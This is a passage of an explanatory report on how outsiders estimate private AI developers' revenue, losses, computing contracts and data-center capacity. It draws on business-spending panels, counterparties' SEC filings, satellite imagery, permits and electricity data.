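Here w is each customer's share of revenue, and Σw² is the sum of the squared shares. Squaring makes large customers count for much more than small ones. At p = 1 percent, (1 − p)/p is 99, and the results are:

| Who the customers are | Σw² | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million equal shoppers | 0.0000001 | 0.3% |
| 250 equal business customers | 0.004 | 63% |
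| Two customers with 12% of revenue each, plus any others | at least 0.0288 | at least 169% |

The last row matches Anthropic's position in 2025. In 2026, five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and those five alone would still have caused an error of at least 111 percent.

The estimates behind the 169 percent error are scattered unevenly around true revenue. About 98 percent of possible panels would include neither of the two large customers and would underestimate revenue by 24 percent on average. Nearly all the rest would include one of them and give an estimate of about 13 times true revenue. An analyst would reject an estimate that high as absurd, but would have no reason to doubt a low one.

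Enlarging the panel reduces the error only slowly. To bring it down to 10 percent, the panel would have to include 29 percent of customers in the case with 250 equal ones, and at least 74 percent in the case with two dominant ones. Deliberately recruiting big buyers works better, since a customer that is certain to be in the panel adds no sampling error. YipitData's enterprise panel, which includes 15 percent of the Fortune 500, partly does this. But if each of Anthropic's two largest customers had a 15 percent chance of being included, and the analyst scaled up their payments accordingly, those two would still cause an error of at least 40 percent.

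The formula also assumes random sampling, but neither panel is a random sample. Firms are in Ramp's data because they chose Ramp's cards or bill payments, and YipitData selects its mid-market companies partly for the quality of their records. The formula measures only the error due to chance. For Ramp's adoption figure of 55.9 percent, that error would be about 0.2 percentage points if the 85,000 firms were a random sample. The gap between Ramp's figure and the Census Bureau's is 36 points. Reweighting by size and industry can correct for having too many software companies, but not for any tendency of Ramp's customers to spend more on AI than similar firms that don't use Ramp.

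### Rankings and departures

Investors may not need an accurate estimate of a company's revenue. Liu argues that a business-spending panel can show which vendors are gaining or losing customers and what departing customers buy instead, sometimes months before the changes appear in funding announcements or earnings calls. She names several companies that YipitData spotted early, including Lovable and Spellbook, but doesn't say how many of its early picks proved wrong.

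There is a sound argument for using panels to rank vendors. A panel with too many technology firms will probably overstate the customer numbers of all AI vendors, but it may still rank them correctly. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites YipitData figures from around the start of 2026, when about 85 percent of the panel used OpenAI and 55 percent used Anthropic. Ramp's shares for January were less than half as high but also showed OpenAI well ahead. When two vendors are close, as they were in April, their order can depend on how the panel's operator identifies payments.

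Growth rates are also easier to estimate than levels, provided that the panel's membership stays fixed. YipitData adjusts for members with incomplete records by comparing them with a benchmark group that has full coverage, according to its help page *What is an Observed Customer?*. If all of a vendor's customers raise their spending by about the same percentage, the estimated growth rate depends little on which of them are in the panel. But if the largest customer cuts its spending while the others carry on as before, the estimate depends heavily on whether the panel includes that customer.

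The same condition applies to departures. Suppose a vendor has 2,000 customers of similar size and loses a tenth of them in a quarter. A 5 percent panel would contain about 100 of the 2,000, and an analyst would notice when about ten of those stopped paying. If the vendor loses one customer that supplied 12 percent of its revenue, there is a 95 percent chance that the panel never contained that customer. The definition of retention can also hide departures. YipitData measures retention over 13 months, and *Further Metric Details* notes that a customer who stops paying and starts again within that time can count as fully retained.

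As with consumer panels, an empty result is informative only when a company claims many customers. A company that claims to sell to 1 percent of US businesses should have about 850 customers in Ramp's data, but one that claims 12 large customers could be telling the truth and still not appear in either panel.

### Comparisons with reported revenue

YipitData tells investors they can use its data to validate a company's growth claims. To judge how reliable that check is, investors would need to see how past estimates compared with audited revenue, but neither YipitData nor Ramp appears to have published a formal comparison for its business-spending data. Anthropic's accounts make a rough comparison possible.

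Token spending on Ramp, across all AI providers, jumped 42 percent in July 2026 and then grew 1.5 percent over August and September combined, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Ramp reported the stall before Anthropic's prospectus became public. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Because firms kept using more tokens, Ramp attributed the stall mainly to falling prices and ruled out a summer lull, which Anthropic's filing mentions as a possible factor.

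The match was worse for Anthropic alone. Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic tokens fell 13 percent in September, while Anthropic's revenue rose by about 4 percent on Blodget's calculation. An investor who used the panel to estimate that month's revenue growth would therefore have got the direction wrong. Both figures could still be right, because Ramp's panel consists of technology-leaning US firms, and Reuters reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 sales came from outside the United States.

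### Weekend use as a test for autonomous AI

Business-spending panels can also give some evidence of how much work AI agents do without people. Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasoned that agents working around the clock would spread token use more evenly over the week. If use were perfectly even, Sundays would account for 14.3 percent. In Ramp's data, Sunday's share was 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5 percent share of ordinary card transactions. They concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

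The data fit that conclusion but do not prove it. An agent that answers customer-service messages for a business supplier will be busiest on weekdays, because that is when customers mostly write, even if no employee supervises it. Agents could also have become more active at weekends while employees' weekday use grew faster, which would lower Sunday's share. And the figures are totals for thousands of firms, so a handful of AI-run organizations could operate seven days a week without visibly changing the pattern.

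## What counterparties' filings revealed about private AI companies

A private company can withhold its accounts, but it can't stop a listed counterparty (the other side of a transaction, such as a supplier, customer or lender) from publishing its own. AI developers rent computers and raise money from investors, and if those suppliers or investors have shares on a US exchange, they must report every quarter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Readers of those reports learned the price of one of Anthropic's main computing contracts and the rough size of OpenAI's losses before either company had published accounts.

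### The rules behind the disclosures

US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer supplies 10 percent or more of its revenue, and how much, but not to name the customer. The SEC used to require the name if losing the customer would seriously harm the company. In 2020 it replaced that rule with a general requirement to describe any dependence on certain customers that matters to investors. Augment predicted in its mock prospectus that Anthropic would have to name every customer above 10 percent. Anthropic didn't name the two customers that each supplied 12 percent of its revenue, which the current rules allow.

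A supplier must also report its remaining performance obligations, the revenue it expects from signed contracts for work it has not yet done. The figure is a total for all customers and does not name them. It covers only what customers are bound to buy, so it excludes payments due after the earliest date a customer can leave without a substantial penalty. Suppliers may also omit contracts of a year or less and most fees that depend on usage.

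The third rule covers investors with significant influence over a company, which the rules presume when an investor holds at least 20 percent of the votes. Such an investor normally applies the equity method, meaning that it records its share of the company's profit or loss as its own. If a start-up loses $100 million, an investor with a 30 percent share records a $30 million loss.

Investors that don't use the equity method mostly report changes in the value of their stake. Augment cites a Fortune report that about half of recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google came from marking up their holdings in Anthropic. Those gains reflected what new investors would pay for Anthropic's shares, and nobody could use them to calculate Anthropic's profit or loss.

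### Anthropic's contract in SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and filed publicly for a stock market listing on 20 May. Its prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use xAI's data centers in Memphis, with lower fees in May and June 2026. The 35 full monthly payments come to $43.75 billion, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the overall total in its headline. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure.

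The contract was much less firm than the headline suggested. The original wording, quoted in Willison (2026), let either party end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two weeks later, put the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia chips and added that notice could be given only after the first three months. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had meanwhile called the deal "a 180-day lease", according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*, which is about the length of those three months plus the notice period. Even at the full rate, six months would cost $7.5 billion, a sixth of the reported total, and SpaceX could count little more than that under the rule on contracted revenue.

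Outsiders could still learn a good deal about Anthropic's costs from SpaceX's May prospectus. The full fee was $3.75 billion a quarter, so readers could tell that Anthropic was taking on a very large new expense. They would have needed an estimate of its existing costs to see that its computing bill might double. Anthropic's later accounts show that it spent about $3.4 billion on computing and infrastructure across all its suppliers in the first quarter of 2026.

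SpaceX's filing did not show whether Anthropic's customers would cover the fees. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors that same month, according to a profile by the investment firm InterCapital. That sum would have paid SpaceX's fees for more than four years, longer than the contract lasts. A supplier's filing can show that a company has money to spend, but the money may come from shareholders, so an AI developer with invented sales could sign the same contract.

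The figure also went out of date quickly. Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended their agreements between May and October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). By the time Anthropic published its own prospectus, the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The new terms bound both sides until January and March 2027, after which either could again leave with 90 days' notice. An analyst using the May figure would have underestimated the full monthly payment by 60 percent.

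### Estimating OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion and paid $11.6 billion of it by September 2025, according to its quarterly report, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. Microsoft used the equity method for the stake, so OpenAI's losses reduced its own earnings. These losses were hard to isolate at first because Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2025 put $4.7 billion under "other" expenses and explained only that most of it came from equity-method investments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*.

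That changed with the results for July to September 2025. Microsoft reported that losses from its OpenAI investment had cut its net income by $3.1 billion, compared with $523 million a year earlier. Analysts used this to estimate OpenAI's total loss:

implied OpenAI loss = loss recorded by Microsoft ÷ Microsoft's share of OpenAI

They disagreed about both numbers on the right. The Deep Dive's *Microsoft Filing Implies $11.5B Loss For OpenAI* divided $3.1 billion by 27 percent. Firoz Valliji, an analyst at Bernstein, started from a $4.1 billion charge and a 32.5 percent stake, and arrived at more than $12 billion, according to Deep News' *Microsoft's Financial Report Suggests OpenAI May Have Incurred $12 Billion Loss*. The four possible combinations give:

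| Loss recorded by Microsoft | Implied OpenAI loss at 27% | Implied OpenAI loss at 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion (after tax) | $11.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $4.1 billion (before tax) | $15.2 billion | $12.6 billion |

The $1 billion gap between the two recorded losses is about a quarter of the larger one, which fits the tax Microsoft saved on its lower income. That saving did not reduce OpenAI's loss, so the calculation should start from the larger figure, $4.1 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that the increased loss was entirely Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, according to the exchange quoted in *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*.

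Microsoft's stake became 27 percent when OpenAI reorganized in late October, after the quarter had ended, and Hood said the new agreement had not affected the quarter. The 32.5 percent figure is therefore the better choice, which makes $12.6 billion the best of the four estimates. The widely repeated $11.5 billion came close only because it used an after-tax loss and a stake that were both too small, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. Even $12.6 billion is uncertain, because OpenAI's investors held convertible interests instead of ordinary shares before the reorganization, and the terms may have divided losses differently.

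OpenAI's audited accounts, leaked in June 2026, provide a check on the method. Zitron published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (2026). OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 was $20.9 billion, an average of $5.2 billion a quarter. The estimate from Microsoft's accounts was more than twice that average.

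Much of the difference probably comes from how accounting rules define a loss. As OpenAI's valuation rose, its investors' convertible interests gained value, and OpenAI had to record the increase as a cost. These changes in value, including those on warrants, accounted for $41.55 billion of OpenAI's $60.35 billion net loss in 2025, before it assigned part of the loss to other owners. If some of the charge fell between July and September, Microsoft's share of the quarter's loss would have included it, but the published figures cover only the full year.

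The Deep Dive wrongly took the implied loss as a sign of how fast OpenAI was burning cash. The estimate for a single quarter was larger than OpenAI's loss for all of 2025 excluding non-cash costs. That full-year loss was around $8 billion, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026), which left out the valuation charge and other non-cash costs such as employees' shares and computing credits from Microsoft.

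The method works better for 2024, when OpenAI's operating loss ($8.78 billion) and net loss ($8.84 billion) were almost equal, so valuation charges can't have distorted the result much. Microsoft's after-tax losses on OpenAI were $523 million in the third quarter and $939 million in the fourth. Adjusting for tax at the rate implied above and dividing by 32.5 percent, Microsoft's assumed share in 2024, gives an OpenAI loss of about $6.0 billion for the second half. That would leave $2.8 billion for the first half, which is believable because OpenAI's losses were growing quickly.

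After the reorganization, the calculation stopped working. For October to December 2025, Microsoft reported a net gain of $7.6 billion from OpenAI, though OpenAI had not become profitable. Under the equity method, an investor records a gain when the company it has invested in sells new shares at a high price, even though the investor's own percentage falls. Suppose an investor owns 40 percent of a start-up with net assets of $10 million, so its share is worth $4 million on paper. New investors then pay $30 million for a quarter of the enlarged company. The first investor now owns 30 percent of $40 million, or $12 million, and records an $8 million gain even though the start-up has earned nothing.

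Microsoft published a single figure that combined this kind of gain with its share of OpenAI's continuing losses, so an outsider who knew only the total could not separate the two. The net gain for the nine months to March 2026 was $5.9 billion, again mostly from dilution, according to a summary of Microsoft's quarterly report on the site Bubbles.

Without the reorganization, Microsoft might soon have stopped recording OpenAI's losses for a different reason. Under the equity method, an investor normally stops recording losses once they equal the amount it has invested plus any further amount it has committed. Microsoft had recorded up to $8.8 billion in losses in the 15 months to September 2025, on top of losses in earlier years, against a total commitment of $13 billion. Another quarter with losses as large as the last could have reached the limit.

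### Contracted revenue at Oracle and CoreWeave

Oracle, which rents out computing capacity, reported that its remaining performance obligations rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in the three months to August 2025. Oracle credited several contracts worth billions of dollars each but did not name OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, which would account for most of the increase.

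Oracle's total alone showed only that somebody had made an enormous commitment. OpenAI was an obvious guess because few companies could plausibly want that much computing power, but support for that guess had to come from a press report. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) later listed Oracle among the suppliers to which OpenAI owed about $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending.

A contract of this size is also weak evidence of the buyer's present income. Spread evenly over five years, $300 billion is $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. Oracle can include a contract in its reported obligations only if it expects to collect the money, but that expectation depended on OpenAI growing very fast or continuing to find investors. Anyone who used those obligations to confirm OpenAI's finances would have been relying on Oracle's judgment of its customer.

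When CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, went public in March 2025, it named Microsoft as its main customer, with 62 percent of its 2024 revenue. But the named customer may not be the final user. If Microsoft uses the rented chips to run OpenAI's models, CoreWeave's customer is still Microsoft. The same month, CoreWeave announced a direct contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. Outsiders learned the buyer's identity from that announcement, because the accounting rules would have required CoreWeave to report only a larger total.

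### An outside tally of Anthropic's commitments

InterCapital tried to add up Anthropic's computing commitments in mid-2026, after the company had filed its draft prospectus confidentially. It used announcements by Anthropic and its suppliers as well as SpaceX's prospectus, and counted about $145 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* and Infobae report the figures that Anthropic itself gave in October:

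| Supplier | InterCapital's tally | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than $100 billion over 10 years | $110 billion through 2036 |
| SpaceX | Up to $45 billion through May 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |
| Google | Amount undisclosed | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 |
| Microsoft | Not included | $44.9 billion |

The tally was close for Amazon, where the two companies had announced the amount, and it matched what SpaceX had disclosed at the time. Most of the shortfall came from Google, where outsiders knew the planned electrical capacity but not the price, and from contracts that Anthropic signed or enlarged later.

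The total was much further off. Anthropic left it blank in its October filing. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion by combining the arrangements described in the filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. A week later Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). InterCapital had found 16 percent of that amount. MarketWatch's upper estimate was about 90 percent of it, but MarketWatch was working from Anthropic's own prospectus and included spending that Anthropic had not firmly committed to.

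New contracts explain only part of the gap in InterCapital's tally. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Unless it signed most of them in the last weeks of June, the tally covered less than half of what Anthropic owed around the time InterCapital made it.

Some of Anthropic's computing comes through companies that exist only to own chips. In a deal known as Big Sky, one such company borrowed $35 billion, bought chips and rented them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. The borrower had no listed shares, but Broadcom did, so the guarantee might appear in Broadcom's public accounts. Outsiders could also learn about the deal from Bloomberg's reporting on the lenders.

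### Payments that never reach a filing

Even very large payments can fall below the 10 percent threshold. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft came to $17.2 billion in 2025, according to Zitron, including $10.6 billion for research and development. Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, so a customer would have had to supply about $28 billion before the rule applied. Anthropic's full fee to SpaceX, at $15 billion a year, was smaller than OpenAI's bill but equal to 80 percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Because the threshold depends on the listed company's size, a smaller supplier may have to disclose a payment that a larger one would not. A deal the size of Akamai's $1.8 billion cloud contract with Anthropic, mentioned in Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power*, would fall far below the threshold at Microsoft.

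Counterparties' filings reveal far less about what an AI developer sells than about what it buys, though its sales are what an investigator most needs to check. A listed company has to disclose a customer that provides a tenth of its revenue, but no equivalent rule makes it list what it pays each supplier. The $303 million that Microsoft paid OpenAI in 2025 became public only through the leak. The fees that cloud providers kept on Anthropic's sales that year were too small to stand out in Amazon's and Google's accounts.

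The information also arrives late. Large listed companies have 40 days to file a quarterly report after the quarter ends, so a contract signed in early January may not appear until May. A private AI company could run out of money or sign a contract that doubles its costs before the next report is due.

These rules usually produce no disclosures when neither side has listed securities. SpaceX disclosed its contract with Anthropic because it happened to be selling shares to the public in the month it signed the deal. If SpaceX had delayed its listing by a year, the contract would probably have stayed private until Anthropic filed its own prospectus five months later. Smaller companies can go unreported even when they buy from listed suppliers. A firm that spends $50 million a year on computing would reach the 10 percent threshold only at a supplier with revenue of $500 million or less.

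## Data centers measured through satellite images, permits and power use

A company that runs mostly on computers may have no shops to photograph, but satellites can photograph the data centers that house its computers. Data centers full of AI chips need heavy cooling, backup generators and a large supply of electricity, and much of that equipment stands outdoors. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, opened a public database that uses satellite images of this equipment to estimate each site's computing capacity. Analysts count cooling fans much as others count cars outside a supermarket, but their result measures a site's capacity, which may have little to do with any company's sales.

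### Finding a site and reading its permits

Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a site from a news report, a company announcement, a commercial database or a social media post. The *Methodology* gives the example of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, which the researchers first read about in the New York Times. They searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the large buildings there, and found that the design matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

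Warehouses and factories can look like data centers from above, so the researchers also check for a combination of equipment that only a data center would have. Cooling units appear as rectangles with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup generators stand in a row along a wall. A substation is usually nearby, and in the United States it looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count fans, the researchers need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

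Permits provide some details that satellite images don't. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists how many generators it will install and how powerful they are. Some applications also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Developers often buy enough generators to power the whole site at peak demand, so the generators' combined capacity roughly indicates how much power the site needs. Epoch AI warns that this estimate is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centers, where backup capacity can be much lower than peak demand. Developers also change their plans after filing, and some local governments don't publish permits online.

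### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

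facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power, which is everything the site draws, to IT power, which is the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Without better evidence, the researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.

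At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From the fans, their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so the permitted capacity is about 212 megawatts, within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

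The permit confirms that the researchers measured the cooling equipment well, but it doesn't establish how much of that cooling the chips need. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists IT power of only 79 MW per building. The cooling overhead should be no larger than the peak PUE, so at Google's default of 1.2, a building with 210.5 MW of cooling could support at least 175 MW. Spare towers might explain the difference, or Google may have left room for hotter chips.

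The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has better documentation. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, developed and operates the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each of the eight buildings at 103 MW, a figure that Crusoe reported. The researchers' preferred estimate of facility power is 147 MW per building, which is 1.4 times as much. For the chips, they use a combined overhead of 1.74 for this type of server, and Nvidia rates the chip itself at up to 1,200 watts. The main results are:

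| | One building | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 103 MW | 824 MW |
| Facility power | 147 MW | about 1,180 MW |
| Chips, if all are the type in the first building | about 49,000 | about 395,000 |
| H100 equivalents | 127,000 | 1,019,000 |

An H100 equivalent is the peak computing performance of one Nvidia H100, an older chip. Each chip in the first building counts as about two and a half H100 equivalents. The campus also contains some newer chips, so the 395,000 figure is only a rough guide to how many machines are there.

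Epoch AI also estimates Abilene's capital cost at $31.2 billion by multiplying 824 MW by $38 billion per gigawatt, the standard rate it applies to every site. The estimate is a reasonable guide to scale, but it isn't separate evidence of what Crusoe and Oracle spent.

### How far off the estimates could be

The researchers used six sources to estimate Abilene's power, including substations, gas turbines, cooling units and company reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, or 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts for the campus. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, lists a planned total of about 1.2 gigawatts, close to the total implied by the researchers' chosen figure of 147 MW per building. This agreement is encouraging, but some of these figures may come from the same company statements. Abilene also doesn't independently test the fan model, because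 the 103 MW figure for IT power came from Crusoe.

Estimates for a site with no company figures would be much less certain. An image shows how many fans a cooling unit has but not how fast they turn, and the same unit can remove very different amounts of heat at different settings. Specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. If fans had been the only evidence at Abilene and had given an estimate of 103 MW for the first building, the true figure could have been anywhere from 52 to 206 MW, enough for between 25,000 and 99,000 chips.

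Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where the researchers had another value for comparison, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that value. But they had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so its errors at unfamiliar sites could well be larger. It is probably better to use the more cautious figure in a footnote, that an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a building estimated at 103 MW, that range is 74 to 144 MW.

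Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a larger error than misjudging fan speed. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The fan model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips.

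Other analysts can inspect Epoch AI's formulas, but they may struggle to repeat its work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method lacks detailed instructions for analyzing the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a rival model that also uses satellite images, but it sells the results to companies and keeps the model private.

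### What the "15 percent" refers to

Epoch AI said its database covered about 15 percent of the world's AI computing when it opened in November 2025. The other 85 percent or so was at sites outside the database. The first 13 sites included, all in the United States, held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, out of roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered to customers worldwide. (These rounded numbers give a share closer to 17 percent.)

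Coverage has since roughly tripled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated it at 44 percent, across 86 sites, in September 2026. By 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because the researchers estimate both the computing at known sites and the number of chips sold worldwide.

Much of the other half may not be secret, because the researchers prioritize large sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024. They acknowledge that data centers below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. A company that wanted to avoid notice could spread its chips across several ordinary buildings of that size.

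### Estimating how much electricity the sites use

Data centers seldom run at full capacity. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covered in late November 2026 had a combined facility power capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, but Epoch AI says that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. For the full Abilene campus, that range is equivalent to 6.2 to 8.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A daytime photograph can't show which end of the range is closer to actual consumption.

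The largest recent attempt to estimate consumption site by site, a Harvard-led study, had the same difficulty. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that cloud companies run or rent. It estimates that they used between 68 and 99 TWh from May 2024 to April 2025, or 1.5 to 2.2 percent of US electricity. The study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026, according to Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*.

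The team started with 675 sites from a commercial database and kept the 403 whose floor area it could establish with the help of maps and satellite images. The database gave the power capacity of 397 of these, and the team predicted the other six from floor area, climate and region. For each site it then calculated:

annual electricity = facility capacity × hours in the year × load factor

The load factor is the average share of its capacity that a site uses. The 403 sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, so running them all at full capacity for 8,760 hours would use about 141 TWh. A load factor of 0.48 gives the low estimate of 68 TWh, 0.58 the central estimate of 82 TWh, and 0.70 the high estimate of 99 TWh. The published range comes entirely from varying this one assumption, which the team applied to every site, so it doesn't show whether a particular building was busy or nearly idle.

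The range also leaves out sites the team could not include. The team compared its figures with those from the International Energy Agency and estimated that the 403 sites accounted for between 56 and 82 percent of the electricity used by US hyperscale data centers.

The study's figures can be partly checked in Virginia, which has 142 of the 403 sites, more than any other state. Those sites used 21.4 TWh, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* puts this at 15.5 percent of the electricity sold in the state in 2024. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimated that data centers bought 28 percent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025.

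The two percentages have different denominators because Dominion serves only part of Virginia. If Dominion sells more than about 55 percent of the state's electricity (15.5 ÷ 28), its data center customers alone used a larger share of the state's power than the study found across all suppliers. Some of that difference would be growth, since Dominion's figure is for a later period, and some would come from smaller data centers that the study deliberately excluded. Where the two figures conflict, Dominion's deserves more weight because it comes from metered use, while the study estimated use with a load factor.

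Oregon's figures are closer together. The study's sites used the equivalent of 18.6 percent of state electricity sales in 2024, while an analysis by the consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia put the data center share at about 23 percent in 2025. Industry growth could account for most of that gap. Guidi told CBS News, in *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some*, that data ending in April 2025 is long out of date by AI standards.

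Utility sales are also becoming a less complete record. Some developers now build gas-fired power plants on or beside their data centers, and this electricity may never cross the public grid. About 2 gigawatts of gas generators were powering four US data centers in June 2026, according to Grist. Companies have proposed another 143 gigawatts, though only about two dozen of the 74 plants had Clean Air Act permits and many may never go ahead. West Virginia, where the Harvard-led team confirmed no hyperscale sites, has more than 15 gigawatts of these proposals. Because gas turbines need air-quality permits, those permits are a better starting point than utility sales for finding data centers with their own gas plants.

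### Testing what companies say about their sites

Satellite images are most useful for disproving a claim. If a developer announces that a building is running and the latest image shows bare soil, the announcement is false under any definition of "running". An image of a finished building is much weaker evidence that the announcement is true.

On 24 March 2026, the third and fourth buildings at the Abilene campus appeared complete in satellite images. Epoch AI did not yet count them as operating, partly because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. On 22 April, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operating, which fits two buildings of 103 MW each. Epoch AI then estimated that the other two started operating in late May. Counting all four in March would have put the campus at 412 MW of IT power and doubled its estimated computing power about two months too soon.

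Oracle made a larger claim in September, when it told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of capacity. The claim was plausible, since images from late July had shown roofs on all eight. The 618 MW is exactly six times 103 MW, which shows only that Oracle and Crusoe use the same figure per building. The researchers assumed "delivered" meant the chips were installed and ready to use, which images of the roofs could not confirm.

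No company statement supports the date for the last two buildings. In March, the eighth building looked roughly as the third had seven months before it opened, so the researchers assumed the eighth would be ready by early November. A quarter of the 824 MW listed for Abilene therefore depends on the builders having kept to their earlier pace. This forecast is sensible, but an investor should not treat it as an observation. Construction sometimes stops, as it did in January 2025 on the second phase of Microsoft's site in Wisconsin.

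Outsiders could observe activity as well as construction at xAI's first data center in Memphis, Tennessee. In early 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 gas turbines there. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, photographed the site from the air and counted 35. The city's mayor replied that only 15 were switched on and that the company was storing the rest. The group then flew a thermal camera over the site and detected heat from 33 of the turbines.

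The first photographs could not settle the dispute, because an idle turbine looks the same as a running one. The thermal images showed which turbines were running during the hour when the aircraft passed over, but not how much electricity each was producing. xAI could also have run fewer turbines the next day. An investigator would need many such flights or the company's fuel bills to estimate a year's consumption.

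### Who uses the building

Local records may not name the owner. Developers often buy land and apply for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements while they negotiate over taxes and electricity. In Louisiana, the paperwork for a utility's request to build new power plants listed the customer as Laidley LLC, a subsidiary of Meta. Distinctive architecture can sometimes identify the owner, as it did with Amazon in Mississippi, but it helps less when a specialist developer builds for someone else.

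Even a correctly identified owner may not be the user. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes can't tell who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, because AI developers' deals to rent computing from cloud companies are often secret. It marks Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user of the Omaha site. At Abilene it could name OpenAI because the companies had publicized the project. When Anthropic began renting xAI's data centers in Memphis, outsiders learned the terms from SpaceX's prospectus. Satellite images don't reveal a new tenant, because the roof and fans stay the same.

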